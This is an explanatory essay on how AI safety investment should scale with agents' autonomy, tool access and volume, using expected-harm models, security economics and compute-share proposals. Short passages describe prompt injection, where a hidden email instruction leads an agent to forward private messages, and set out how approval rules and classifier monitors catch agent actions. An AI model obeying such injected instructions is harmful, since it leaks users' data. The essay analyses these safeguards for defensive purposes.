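# How safety investment should scale with AI agents' autonomy, tool access and deployment volume

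## What autonomy, tool access, volume and safety investment mean

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files, sending messages or moving money. A chatbot can draft a refund email for a person to send, while an agent can send the email and issue the refund itself. Businesses are giving agents longer tasks, connecting them to more systems and running more of them, and each of these changes creates more chances for an error or an attack to do damage. Developers, who train the models, and deployers, who put agents to work, have to decide how much money, computing power and staff time to put into safety as the use of agents grows, and when to hold back on using agents instead.

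The definition of an agent comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent handling an expense claim. The agent reads each photographed receipt, picks out the amount and vendor, files the expense in the company's system and checks the result. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask the user whether to look up the expense policy before trying again. It repeats this loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting until it finishes or needs help. A safety measure can apply to any of the four parts that shape what the agent does: the model, the instructions and guardrails around the model, the tools, and the environment of files and systems in which it runs.

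### Autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design choice and ranks it by the role that remains for the user. The paper follows one request through five levels, with the same model, tools and computer at each. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

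1. Operator: the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user asks, and completes lines of code.
2. Collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. The user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and works over long stretches, and asks the user which strands of the literature to pursue. The user can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but cannot take the controls.
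4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when something blocks it or an action needs sign-off, for example a login, a key for a data service or the format of the final report.
5. Observer: the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and charts. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) uses a different five-level scale, based on what an agent can do. An agent ranks higher as it gains memory, planning and the ability to revise its own strategies. The user's role is a more useful measure for decisions about safeguards, because a deployer can change it without changing the model. But the deployer does not control it completely, since autonomy also depends on how users choose to supervise, as Anthropic points out. A user who switches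 on automatic approval, for example, has moved some way from approver towards observer.

### Tool access and deployment volume

Tool access covers the actions an agent can take, the systems it can reach and its permissions in those systems. It can vary independently of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator, so it has high autonomy and almost no tool access. An agent that can access all of a company's systems but asks before every step is the opposite case.

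*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 published agent tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. Breadth also matters, because a tool that moves the mouse can operate almost any program on the computer, while one that sends cryptocurrency can do only that.

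Tools that only read are safer, but they can still cause harm. An agent that reads an inbox may come across an email with hidden instructions to forward private messages (an attack called prompt injection). Visiting a web page can also leak data. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed recorded agent runs against several approval rules. They could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A rule that asks for approval before any change would have stopped the agent at that action in 18 of them, and a rule that also treated web visits as a possible leak would have done so in all 29.

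*Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as reversible if another action exactly cancels it, and as irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent or person doing the repair already has the power to write it back, and that no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. Deleting a mistaken public post doesn't fully undo it if people have already read it, and restoring a file from a saved copy can wipe out what a colleague wrote in the meantime.

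Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings classify 62% of 536 tools as read-only and 21.5% as irreversible. These labels are not very reliable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, 75 of the new ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe.

Deployment volume is the number of agent runs, and of actions within them, over a period. A run is one task from request to finish. At high volume, even a small share of actions can be a large number. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions on its public platform were irreversible, which at 200,000 actions a day would be 1,600 irreversible actions daily. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring agents, argues that insurers should measure usage directly, for example by counting calls to the model. The usual stand-in is company size, which would be the same for a firm that occasionally runs an internal summarising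 bot and an equally large one with many customer-service agents.

Autonomy, tool access and volume together set a deployment's exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm that it creates.

### Three kinds of safety investment

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that people spend, and the use they forgo, to make harm less likely or less severe. A safeguard is a specific measure taken for that purpose, such as a permission limit or a monitor.

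A fixed-cost safeguard is one that a company pays for once per model or system. Anthropic says that when it trains Claude, it constructs ambiguous situations and rewards the model for pausing to ask instead of assuming. This training costs the same whether customers run the model a thousand times or a billion times, and so do tests before release.

A per-action safeguard uses computing power or a person's time every time the agent acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier, a second AI system that checks each of the coding agent's tool calls for destructive steps, such as mass deletion of files, before it runs. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring of its most capable models, which adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Human approval is also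 a per-action safeguard, but it becomes less reliable with repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who have to approve action after action stop paying close attention.

Forgone use is the value that a company or its customers give up by waiting or doing less. It may never show up in a safety budget. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a delay in which OpenAI halted some training of its newest models while it strengthened its security. Pacing is a developer's deliberate slowing of AI capabilities growth so that safety work can keep up. Narrower permissions are the everyday form of forgone use. A user who lets an agent read a calendar but not send invitations loses some convenience and rules out one kind of mistake.

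### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome times its cost, summed over outcomes. For a firm that runs agents every day, a basic version is:

expected harm per day = runs × actions per run × chance of a serious uncaught error per action × average cost of such an error

Insurance pricing has the same core. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* builds its premium on severity times probability times usage.

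A hypothetical firm runs agents 10,000 times a day with 20 actions per run, for a total of 200,000 actions. Each action has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of containing a serious error that nobody catches, and such an error costs $50,000 on average. The firm should therefore expect 0.2 of these errors a day, or one every five days, and $10,000 of harm a day. This is residual harm, the expected harm that remains after safeguards, because the formula counts only uncaught errors.

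Now suppose the firm handles ten times as many runs, gives the agents longer tasks with three times as many actions, and connects them to systems where an error costs five times as much. The chance of error per action stays the same. The agents now take 6 million actions and make six serious errors a day, at $250,000 each. Expected harm is $1.5 million a day, 150 times what it was before, although no single factor rose more than tenfold.

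The expansion doesn't change the cost of a fixed-cost safeguard, but a safeguard with a constant price per action becomes thirty times as expensive. If a person had to approve every action and each approval took ten seconds, the firm would need about 70 full-time reviewers before the expansion and more than 2,000 after it.

Autonomy does not appear in the formula under its own name. It lengthens runs, and it also affects how many errors go uncaught. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, make the second effect explicit:

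E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure turns into harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. If an agent makes a serious error once in 100,000 actions and checks stop nine in ten of those errors, one gets through per million actions, which is the illustrative firm's rate. Without the checks, the same model's rate would be ten times as high. Srivastava and Sah's main case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that released software with a configuration error in 2012. The error reactivated old code, the system kept placing orders on its own, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it.

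Tool access mainly affects the cost term, which also depends on whether the firm can undo the damage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) multiplies the size of the damage by the chance that nobody detects it in time and repairs it. If an error does $100,000 of damage and the firm fully repairs half of such errors in time, the average cost is $50,000.

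The formula holds under several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- The factors do not influence each other. Ten times the runs gives ten times the harm only if the error chance and the cost stay put. Srivastava and Sah likewise assume that the failure rate does not depend on automation, and they concede that highly automated systems may get more testing, or may meet more unusual cases because they handle more decisions.
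- The average cost is an average over the errors that happen, which can differ from an average over all actions. Suppose half the firm's actions had an error chance of 1.5 in a million and a cost of $90,000, and the other half 0.5 in a million and $10,000. The plain averages are still one in a million and $50,000, but true expected harm is $14,000 a day, because errors fall more often where they are expensive.
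- Harm comes from errors. An agent that faithfully carries out a criminal's request has made no error in this sense, and the formula leaves out the damage. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, accordingly labels the product of failure, harm and severity a failure-attributable loss and does not present it as a universal risk score.
- Someone can put a price on the harm. This is reasonable for a mistaken payment, and much less so for a death or a leaked medical record.

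*CASEL* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when an agent should go ahead with a tool call, notes that expected losses add up across actions even if one error makes the next more likely. Whether errors are independent still greatly affects how the losses are spread over time.

### What an average hides

Tail risk is the risk from very rare outcomes with very large losses, and a daily average can hide it. Suppose a second firm's only risk is a 1-in-100,000 chance each day of an error that costs $1 billion. Its expected harm is also $10,000 a day. The first firm loses $50,000 every five days or so and can treat this as a running cost. The second firm has a 96% chance of no losses in ten years, and its agents would look perfectly safe in its records for that period.

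Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reject "probability times consequence" as a definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and its consequence. An analyst can use the list to draw a curve that shows the chance of exceeding any given size of loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, keeps expected value as its primary definition but also presents the curve. That seems the sensible compromise for agents too, because expected value is useful for comparing deployments as long as nobody mistakes it for the whole risk.

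Agents are especially prone to clustered losses because so many of them share a model. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, so a defect in one provider's model can hit thousands of companies at once. At the illustrative firm after its expansion, an average of six errors a day could mean six every day, or none for 364 days and 2,190 on the day after a faulty model update. The loss on that day would be about $548 million, more than Knight Capital's. The formula gives $1.5 million a day in both cases.

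How far to rely on such averages, and on the error rates that go into them, is a large part of what divides four positions on safety investment:

- Spend according to expected harm: a firm should keep adding safeguards as long as they prevent more harm than they cost.
- Reserve a fixed share: developers should set aside a minimum percentage of their money or computing power for safety, whatever the current harm estimates are.
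- Tie controls to risk tiers: a system should have to meet stricter requirements once it crosses a set line, such as a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.
- Limit deployment to what the safety evidence supports: agents should get more autonomy, tools and volume only as far as tests and experience show that the safeguards can cope.

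## Setting safety spending by expected harm

A firm that sets safety spending by expected harm should keep spending until one more dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm. Before that point, withholding a dollar costs somebody more than the firm saves, and beyond it the money would do more good elsewhere. Computing power, staff time and forgone use count as spending along with cash, provided someone can price them. If the estimates are right, no other rule gives a lower total of safety costs and harm. Anyone who prefers a fixed share or risk tiers therefore needs a reason to distrust the estimates or to doubt that firms will count all the harm.

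### Why proportionate spending need not rise in proportion

The size of the budget depends on how quickly harm falls as spending rises. Suppose that a firm spends s dollars a day on safeguards and that

expected harm = L × exp(−s/c)

Here L is the expected harm without the safeguards, and c is the spending that cuts harm to 37% of its starting level. Spending another c cuts the remainder to 37% again, which leaves 14% of the original harm. The firm wants the lowest total of spending and harm, s + L × exp(−s/c). One more dollar of spending prevents (L/c) × exp(−s/c) dollars of harm. Setting that equal to one dollar gives

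best s = c × ln(L/c)

and putting this back into the first formula leaves a residual harm of exactly c. If L is smaller than c, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm, and the firm should spend nothing.

The illustrative firm has expected harm (L) of $10,000 a day. If each additional $2,000 a day (c) spent on new safeguards cuts the remaining harm to 37% of what it was, the firm should spend 2,000 × ln(5), or about $3,200 a day, which cuts harm to $2,000 a day. After the expansion, L is $1.5 million a day and the best budget is 2,000 × ln(750), or about $13,200 a day. The budget rises only about fourfold while L rises 150-fold, because the extra $10,000 a day pays for five more cuts to 37%, which roughly offset the rise in L.

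This curve is optimistic about safeguards because it assumes that each new layer catches the same share of whatever the earlier layers missed. Two monitors built on the same model may well miss the same attacks. A more cautious assumption is that harm falls as a power of spending, s^(−a). With a = 1, the firm has to double its spending to halve the harm. The best budget then grows as L^(1/(1+a)). For a = 1 this is the square root of L, so a 150-fold rise in L raises the best budget about 12-fold. If harm is L × 1,000/s for any budget above $1,000 a day, the firm should spend about $3,200 a day before the expansion, as in the other case, but $38,700 after it. Residual harm also rises 12-fold, from $3,200 to $38,700 a day.

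A proportionate safety budget therefore need not grow as fast as expected harm. A fourfold or twelvefold increase can be the right response to 150 times the harm, and strict proportionality can be wasteful. Suppose a company runs both the small and the large deployment, with the exponential curve and a c of $2,000 for each. Under the rule, it spends $3,200 on the small one and $13,200 on the large one, which leaves $4,000 of harm a day in total. If it divided the same money in proportion to expected harm, the small deployment would get about $110 and total harm would be about $9,900 a day.

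The rule also helps the firm decide whether to expand at all. With the exponential curve, expanding raises safety spending by about $10,000 a day and leaves residual harm unchanged, so it is worth doing if it brings in more than that. This assumes c is fixed, but c may rise with volume, especially for safeguards the firm pays for per action.

### The 37% ceiling

Economists had already derived the same rule for computer security. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) considers a firm protecting information such as a customer list. An attack occurs with probability t and succeeds with probability v (the information's vulnerability), and a successful attack costs the firm λ. The expected loss without further protection is t × v × λ, which corresponds to L above. Spending on protection makes attacks less likely to succeed, but each dollar achieves less than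 the one before.

Gordon and Loeb try two formulas for the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z. One is v/(αz + 1)^β, a power curve in which α and β measure how productive the spending is. The other is v^(αz + 1), the exponential curve again, with c = 1/(α × ln(1/v)). With either formula, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

The illustrative firm spends the equivalent of 32% of its expected harm on safety before the expansion and less than 1% after it. It would come closest to the ceiling if L were about $5,400, when it should spend $2,000, so the ceiling is a poor target for a budget. On the power curve with β = 1, the best budget never exceeds 25% of expected harm.

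Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proves that the ceiling holds much more widely, whenever the chance of a breach is log-convex in spending. This means that each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. Let H be the harm that remains at the best budget s. The last dollar of that budget prevents one dollar of harm, which is a fraction 1/H of what remains. Earlier dollars cut harm at least as fast in percentage terms, so the original harm L must have been at least H × exp(s/H). It follows that s/L is at most (s/H) × exp(−s/H), which is never larger than 1/e. Lelarge notes that such a curve arises when a firm can choose among many independent protections, each of which multiplies the risk by some factor, and buys the best value first.

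Some agent deployments will not meet the conditions for the ceiling:

- Some threats have a complete fix. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructs curves on which enough money removes the risk entirely. The best budget can then approach 50% of expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions, and almost 100% if one drops a technical requirement about smoothness. The intuition is easy. If $9,900 a day would remove $10,000 of harm, and each dollar removes the same amount until the harm is gone, the firm should pay all of it.
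- Some safeguards have a fixed cost. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has basic security in place and can buy a little more at a time. Suppose instead that the illustrative firm must pay $4,000 a day before its new safeguards do anything. Its best budget before the expansion is then $7,200, or 72% of expected harm, and it still comes out about $800 ahead. At a fixed cost of $5,000, it should do without the safeguards while it is small and buy them once it has expanded.
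- Attackers may respond. Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as given. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and concludes that the defender should generally spend more than Gordon and Loeb's model implies. This fits agents that read emails and web pages, where better tool access makes an attack more rewarding.
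- Some losses are catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb exclude these, because a firm facing ruin would not treat a gamble and a certain loss as equal just because their averages match.

The last condition matters most for the general argument. With the same c, the rule sets a budget of $3,200 a day both for the illustrative firm and for one whose $10,000 of expected harm comes entirely from a rare billion-dollar error. Gordon and Loeb point out that a risk-averse firm should spend more, and that how much more depends on how risk-averse it is. The expected-harm budget is therefore better treated as a minimum for tail risks.

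Under Gordon and Loeb's exponential formula, protection becomes extremely expensive as vulnerability approaches certainty, so the best budget rises with vulnerability and then falls back to zero. In one of their examples, with a t × λ of $400,000, the firm should protect only information whose vulnerability is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Similarly, if almost any hidden instruction can hijack an agent, another filter may be a waste of money, and removing the agent's ability to send messages may be a better investment. Gordon and Loeb mention the extreme version of that choice, a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly secure but useless.

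### Jones's estimate for society as a whole

Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies the rule to the largest possible loss, human extinction, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones asks what share of gross domestic product (GDP) a society should spend on making extinction from AI less likely. The answer covers society's total spending on AI risk, so a company cannot use it to set the budget for one deployment. But it shows how the rule applies when the stakes are enormous and nobody has measured how well the safeguards work.

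Jones starts with the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use to assess safety rules, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, spreading the sum over that time gives 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%, although he does not claim that this was the right amount.

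In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption C and safety spending x. Extinction happens with probability δ(x), once, at the end of a period of several years. The best choice satisfies

u′(C) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction that the person gives up with the last dollar of consumption. The right side is the amount by which that dollar reduces the extinction risk, times the discounted value of the life that would follow. This is the dollar-for-dollar test again, with well-being in place of money. Jones rearranges it as

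share of income spent / share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. He first tries cautious numbers. Effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1%, and a life is worth 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The product is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's full model uses the exponential curve with a floor, because some of the risk may remain however much society spends. Its effectiveness parameter, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. The baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable, a ξ of 0.5 and ten years until the danger comes. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years this adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total risk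 from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending per year, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| 20% of the risk is removable, instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |
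| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best budget by less than half, so here too spending rises less than proportionally. The best budget is smaller than in the baseline when safeguards work much worse, because buying a lot of them isn't worthwhile. It is also smaller when they work much better, because a little spending removes most of the risk. The formula c × ln(L/c) follows the same pattern, rising with c up to a point and then falling.

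Under some assumptions the best budget is zero. Jones's condition for this is approximately

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where T is the number of years until the danger comes and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. By then a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. One percent of 120 is 1.2, and half of that is 0.6. The left side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which means that the first dollar prevents about three dollars of harm. If ξ or the removable share were five times lower, the left side would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing. The same goes for a total risk of 0.1%. This is the case of L smaller than c, on a much larger scale.

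Jones then runs 10 million simulations with random values. The risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so it falls between those amounts in fewer than 2%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs with a best budget of zero falls to 12.8%.

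The 8.1% is an average over ranges that Jones picked, and each run finds the best budget for someone who knows the true values. A government that doesn't know them has to choose one budget for all cases, and the best choice may differ from that average. The gap in the distribution is a more solid result. If the risk is real and money can reduce it, a token budget is almost never right. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones says that he cannot give the exact number but that it is far above current spending. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

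### When nobody knows how well safeguards work

Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls Jones's paper admirably bold but questions most of its inputs. The main difficulty is the effectiveness of spending, which nobody has measured. With a 1% risk and a life valued at $10 million, the best budget is roughly $100,000 per person times the effectiveness. An effectiveness of 0.01 would give $1,000 per person, though Lashkari puts two question marks over this step. Jones's baseline gives 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000, mostly because effectiveness is higher there, at about 0.28 at the optimum.

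Lashkari also doubts the risk estimates. Their leading source is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose answers may reflect overconfidence or the framing of the questions. Lashkari quotes critics who object that people already worried about existential risk funded the survey, and that many of its questions take their point of view. Jones can fairly reply that he uses 1%, while the survey's median answers were 5% or 10%. Defining safety spending is a harder problem. Most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also change how companies develop AI, so society can't choose its safety budget separately from its pace of development, although the two are separate choices in the model.

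Unknown effectiveness is a smaller obstacle for ordinary agent errors. The rule requires only the effect of the next dollar, which a firm can estimate by adding a monitor to some of its runs and comparing the results. Until it has that estimate, the firm can use the exponential curve to compare the costs of guessing wrong. Suppose the expanded firm believes that c is $2,000 and spends $13,200 a day. If c is really $1,000, the safeguards are more effective than the firm believed, and it wastes about $4,900 a day compared with the best budget. If c is really $4,000, the safeguards are less effective, $54,800 of harm a day remains, and the firm's total daily cost is about $40,000 above the minimum. In this example, overestimating the safeguards costs about eight times as much as underestimating them by the same factor, which is a reason to spend more than the central estimate suggests.

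That reply does not apply to rare disasters. A firm can't learn from a month of partial monitoring how much a safeguard reduces a 1-in-100,000 chance, and Jones's figures depend on this kind of number. Lashkari raises the possibility of planning for the worst plausible probability instead of a single estimate. This would replace the expected-harm rule with a method for choosing without known probabilities.

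### Harm that falls on other people

A firm that applies the rule only to its own losses will spend too little whenever others bear part of the harm. Economists call the harm that falls on others an externality. If an agent leaks a customer's medical records, the customer suffers much of the damage, and the firm pays only for the part that reaches it through lawsuits, fines and lost business.

Suppose the illustrative firm faces the exponential curve and bears a fifth of the harm its agents do. After the expansion, its share of expected harm is $300,000 a day instead of $1.5 million, so it spends $10,000 a day on safety instead of $13,200. Its budget is only a quarter too small, but the total remaining harm is $10,000 a day instead of $2,000. In general, when a firm bears a fraction f of the harm, the total remaining harm is c/f. Before the expansion, the firm's share of expected harm is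 only $2,000 a day, which equals c, so it spends nothing on safety.

Computer security has had this problem for years. In Lelarge's model of a network, each user who protects a computer also makes everyone else safer, since it can no longer spread a virus. Users ignore that benefit to others, so they always invest less than would be best for the whole network. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise warns that externalities may lead private firms to underinvest in security even when they act rationally. Deployers of agents that exchange messages and share data would be in a similar position.

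Competition among AI developers makes the problem worse. Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory keeps racing because it reasons that slowing down alone would not stop the others, and that it may be the safest of them anyway. He says the laboratories' decisions have huge externalities, and suggests taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

Countries can also leave the cost to one another. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest far more, but compares his value of life with the value implied by government spending on asteroid risk. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion of US spending halved the risk of an asteroid wiping out the American population, reducing it by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected lives saved at roughly $0.75 million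 each, compared with Jones's figure of $7.5 million. European spending per person is about half the American level, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, countries may be relying on others to pay, or people may not regard extinction as the sum of all the individual deaths. The last explanation would undermine Jones's calculation, while the first two would explain why governments fail to act on it.

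A supporter of the expected-harm rule can accept nearly all of this. The rule is meant to count harm to everyone, and it goes wrong when a firm counts only its own losses. The remedy is to make the firm pay for the harm it causes others, through liability, a tax or insurance premiums that reflect the risk. Each of these requires someone outside the firm to estimate the harm. If courts or regulators can't do that, the case for simpler requirements becomes much stronger.

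### Whether future generations count

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If their lives count fully, the expected harm from even a tiny extinction risk can outweigh every other consideration. Jones leaves future people out of his baseline. When he includes a single future generation, as large as the present one and with lives worth twice as much, the best budget rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Critics could fairly say that a rule gives little guidance when its answer depends so heavily on a disputed moral question.

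In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reply that governments can leave the question open, because the interests of people alive today already justify much more spending. They consider a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion, and assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, discounted by 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. Americans alive today would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion.

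The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but do not measure. The programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only people alive today count, so the conservative version of their case has little room for error. They think 0.5 points more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest goes to protection against pandemics. The calculation supports spending to prevent catastrophes in general better than it supports any particular budget for AI.

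Shulman and Thornley think that governments should not set budgets by the full value of future generations, even if that value is real. Such a policy would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. It would also reduce risk by less than one might expect, because safeguards overlap. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of infecting that many people, and early detection would halve the chance that such an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. Once a government has funded every safeguard that passes an ordinary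 cost-benefit test, they argue, a much larger budget would reduce the risk only a little further.

They would still give future generations some weight, based on what living people are willing to pay on their behalf. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe. This matters for developers and governments whose decisions affect the risk of extinction, but it doesn't change the budget of a firm deciding how closely to check its agents' refunds and file edits.

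## Reserving a minimum share of money or compute for safety

A developer can commit in advance to devoting a fixed share of its computing power (compute), say 10%, to safety. This avoids most of the estimates that make the expected-harm rule hard to apply. A fixed share is most attractive for rare disasters, where the estimates are weakest, and for harm to other people, which a firm has little reason to estimate honestly.

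If a company reserves a fixed share of its spending for safety, the safety budget grows with the business, and nobody has to argue for each increase. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. A safety team with a fixed share of that spending would have had about four times the budget after a year. Outsiders can also check a share more easily than a risk estimate. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

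A sensible minimum share depends on how large the danger is and how much safety work reduces it. The best-known proposals range from a fifth to a third, but they are shares of different things.

### From OpenAI's pledge to minimum compute shares

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI used ten times as much compute over those four years as it had secured by July 2023, the pledge would be 2% of the total.

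The team that was supposed to get the compute lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for compute. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI did not regularly publish how much compute it gave the team, so outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall in time to object.

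Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for a larger share, at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets, to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. The amount reserved this way does grow with the budget. Because it is a share of money, it also covers salaries, and including "ethical use" makes the category wider than OpenAI's.

The proposals of 2026 are again about compute, but they would bind companies by law. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It suggests that the US government could require AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for everything else, including all research that makes models more capable. Bengio's target would let a company spend two-thirds of its research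 budget on capabilities, whereas this plan would nearly stop capability research. The government would measure the models' capabilities and adjust the minimums accordingly.

Lifland and colleagues want lower risk and regard minimum shares as an imperfect substitute for it. They would prefer to eventually cap risk itself, for example by keeping the chance of existential catastrophe below 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors. They recommend starting with simpler rules because the cap needs more preparation and depends on subjective assessments.

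A second proposal from the same group limits capability research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes capping it at 15% of a company's compute, and roughly estimates that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in AI progress by a year. The freed compute would go to customers and safety research, but the company could decide how to split it between them.

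### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) is unusual in publishing an actual share. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The total excludes the compute used to answer customers' requests. The estimate also covers only one week, and a large training run could make the share quite different in another week.

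Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, which news accounts describe in two ways. EconoTimes reports it as the share of research compute used for AI-led research. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, reports it as the share of that AI-led research devoted to safety. If the second reading is correct, safety's share of AI-led research is about twice its share of research overall.

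Comparing the 6% with the proposals requires knowing how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. According to the company's registration statement, which Gan cites, paying customers accounted for no more than 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the other 73% all went to research, safety would get a little over 4% of the total, about a sixth of what Lifland and colleagues would require. On the same assumption, Bengio's third, applied to compute, would be about 24% of the total. Some of that 73% served free users and internal needs, so safety's actual share may well be lower than 4%.

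The share of a company's compute that goes to R&D can change quickly. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. If 6% of R&D compute had been reserved for safety in both years, safety's share of total compute would have fallen from 4.5% to 3%, while the reported percentage stayed at 6%. A rule should therefore specify which budget the share is taken from, and a share of total compute is harder to erode.

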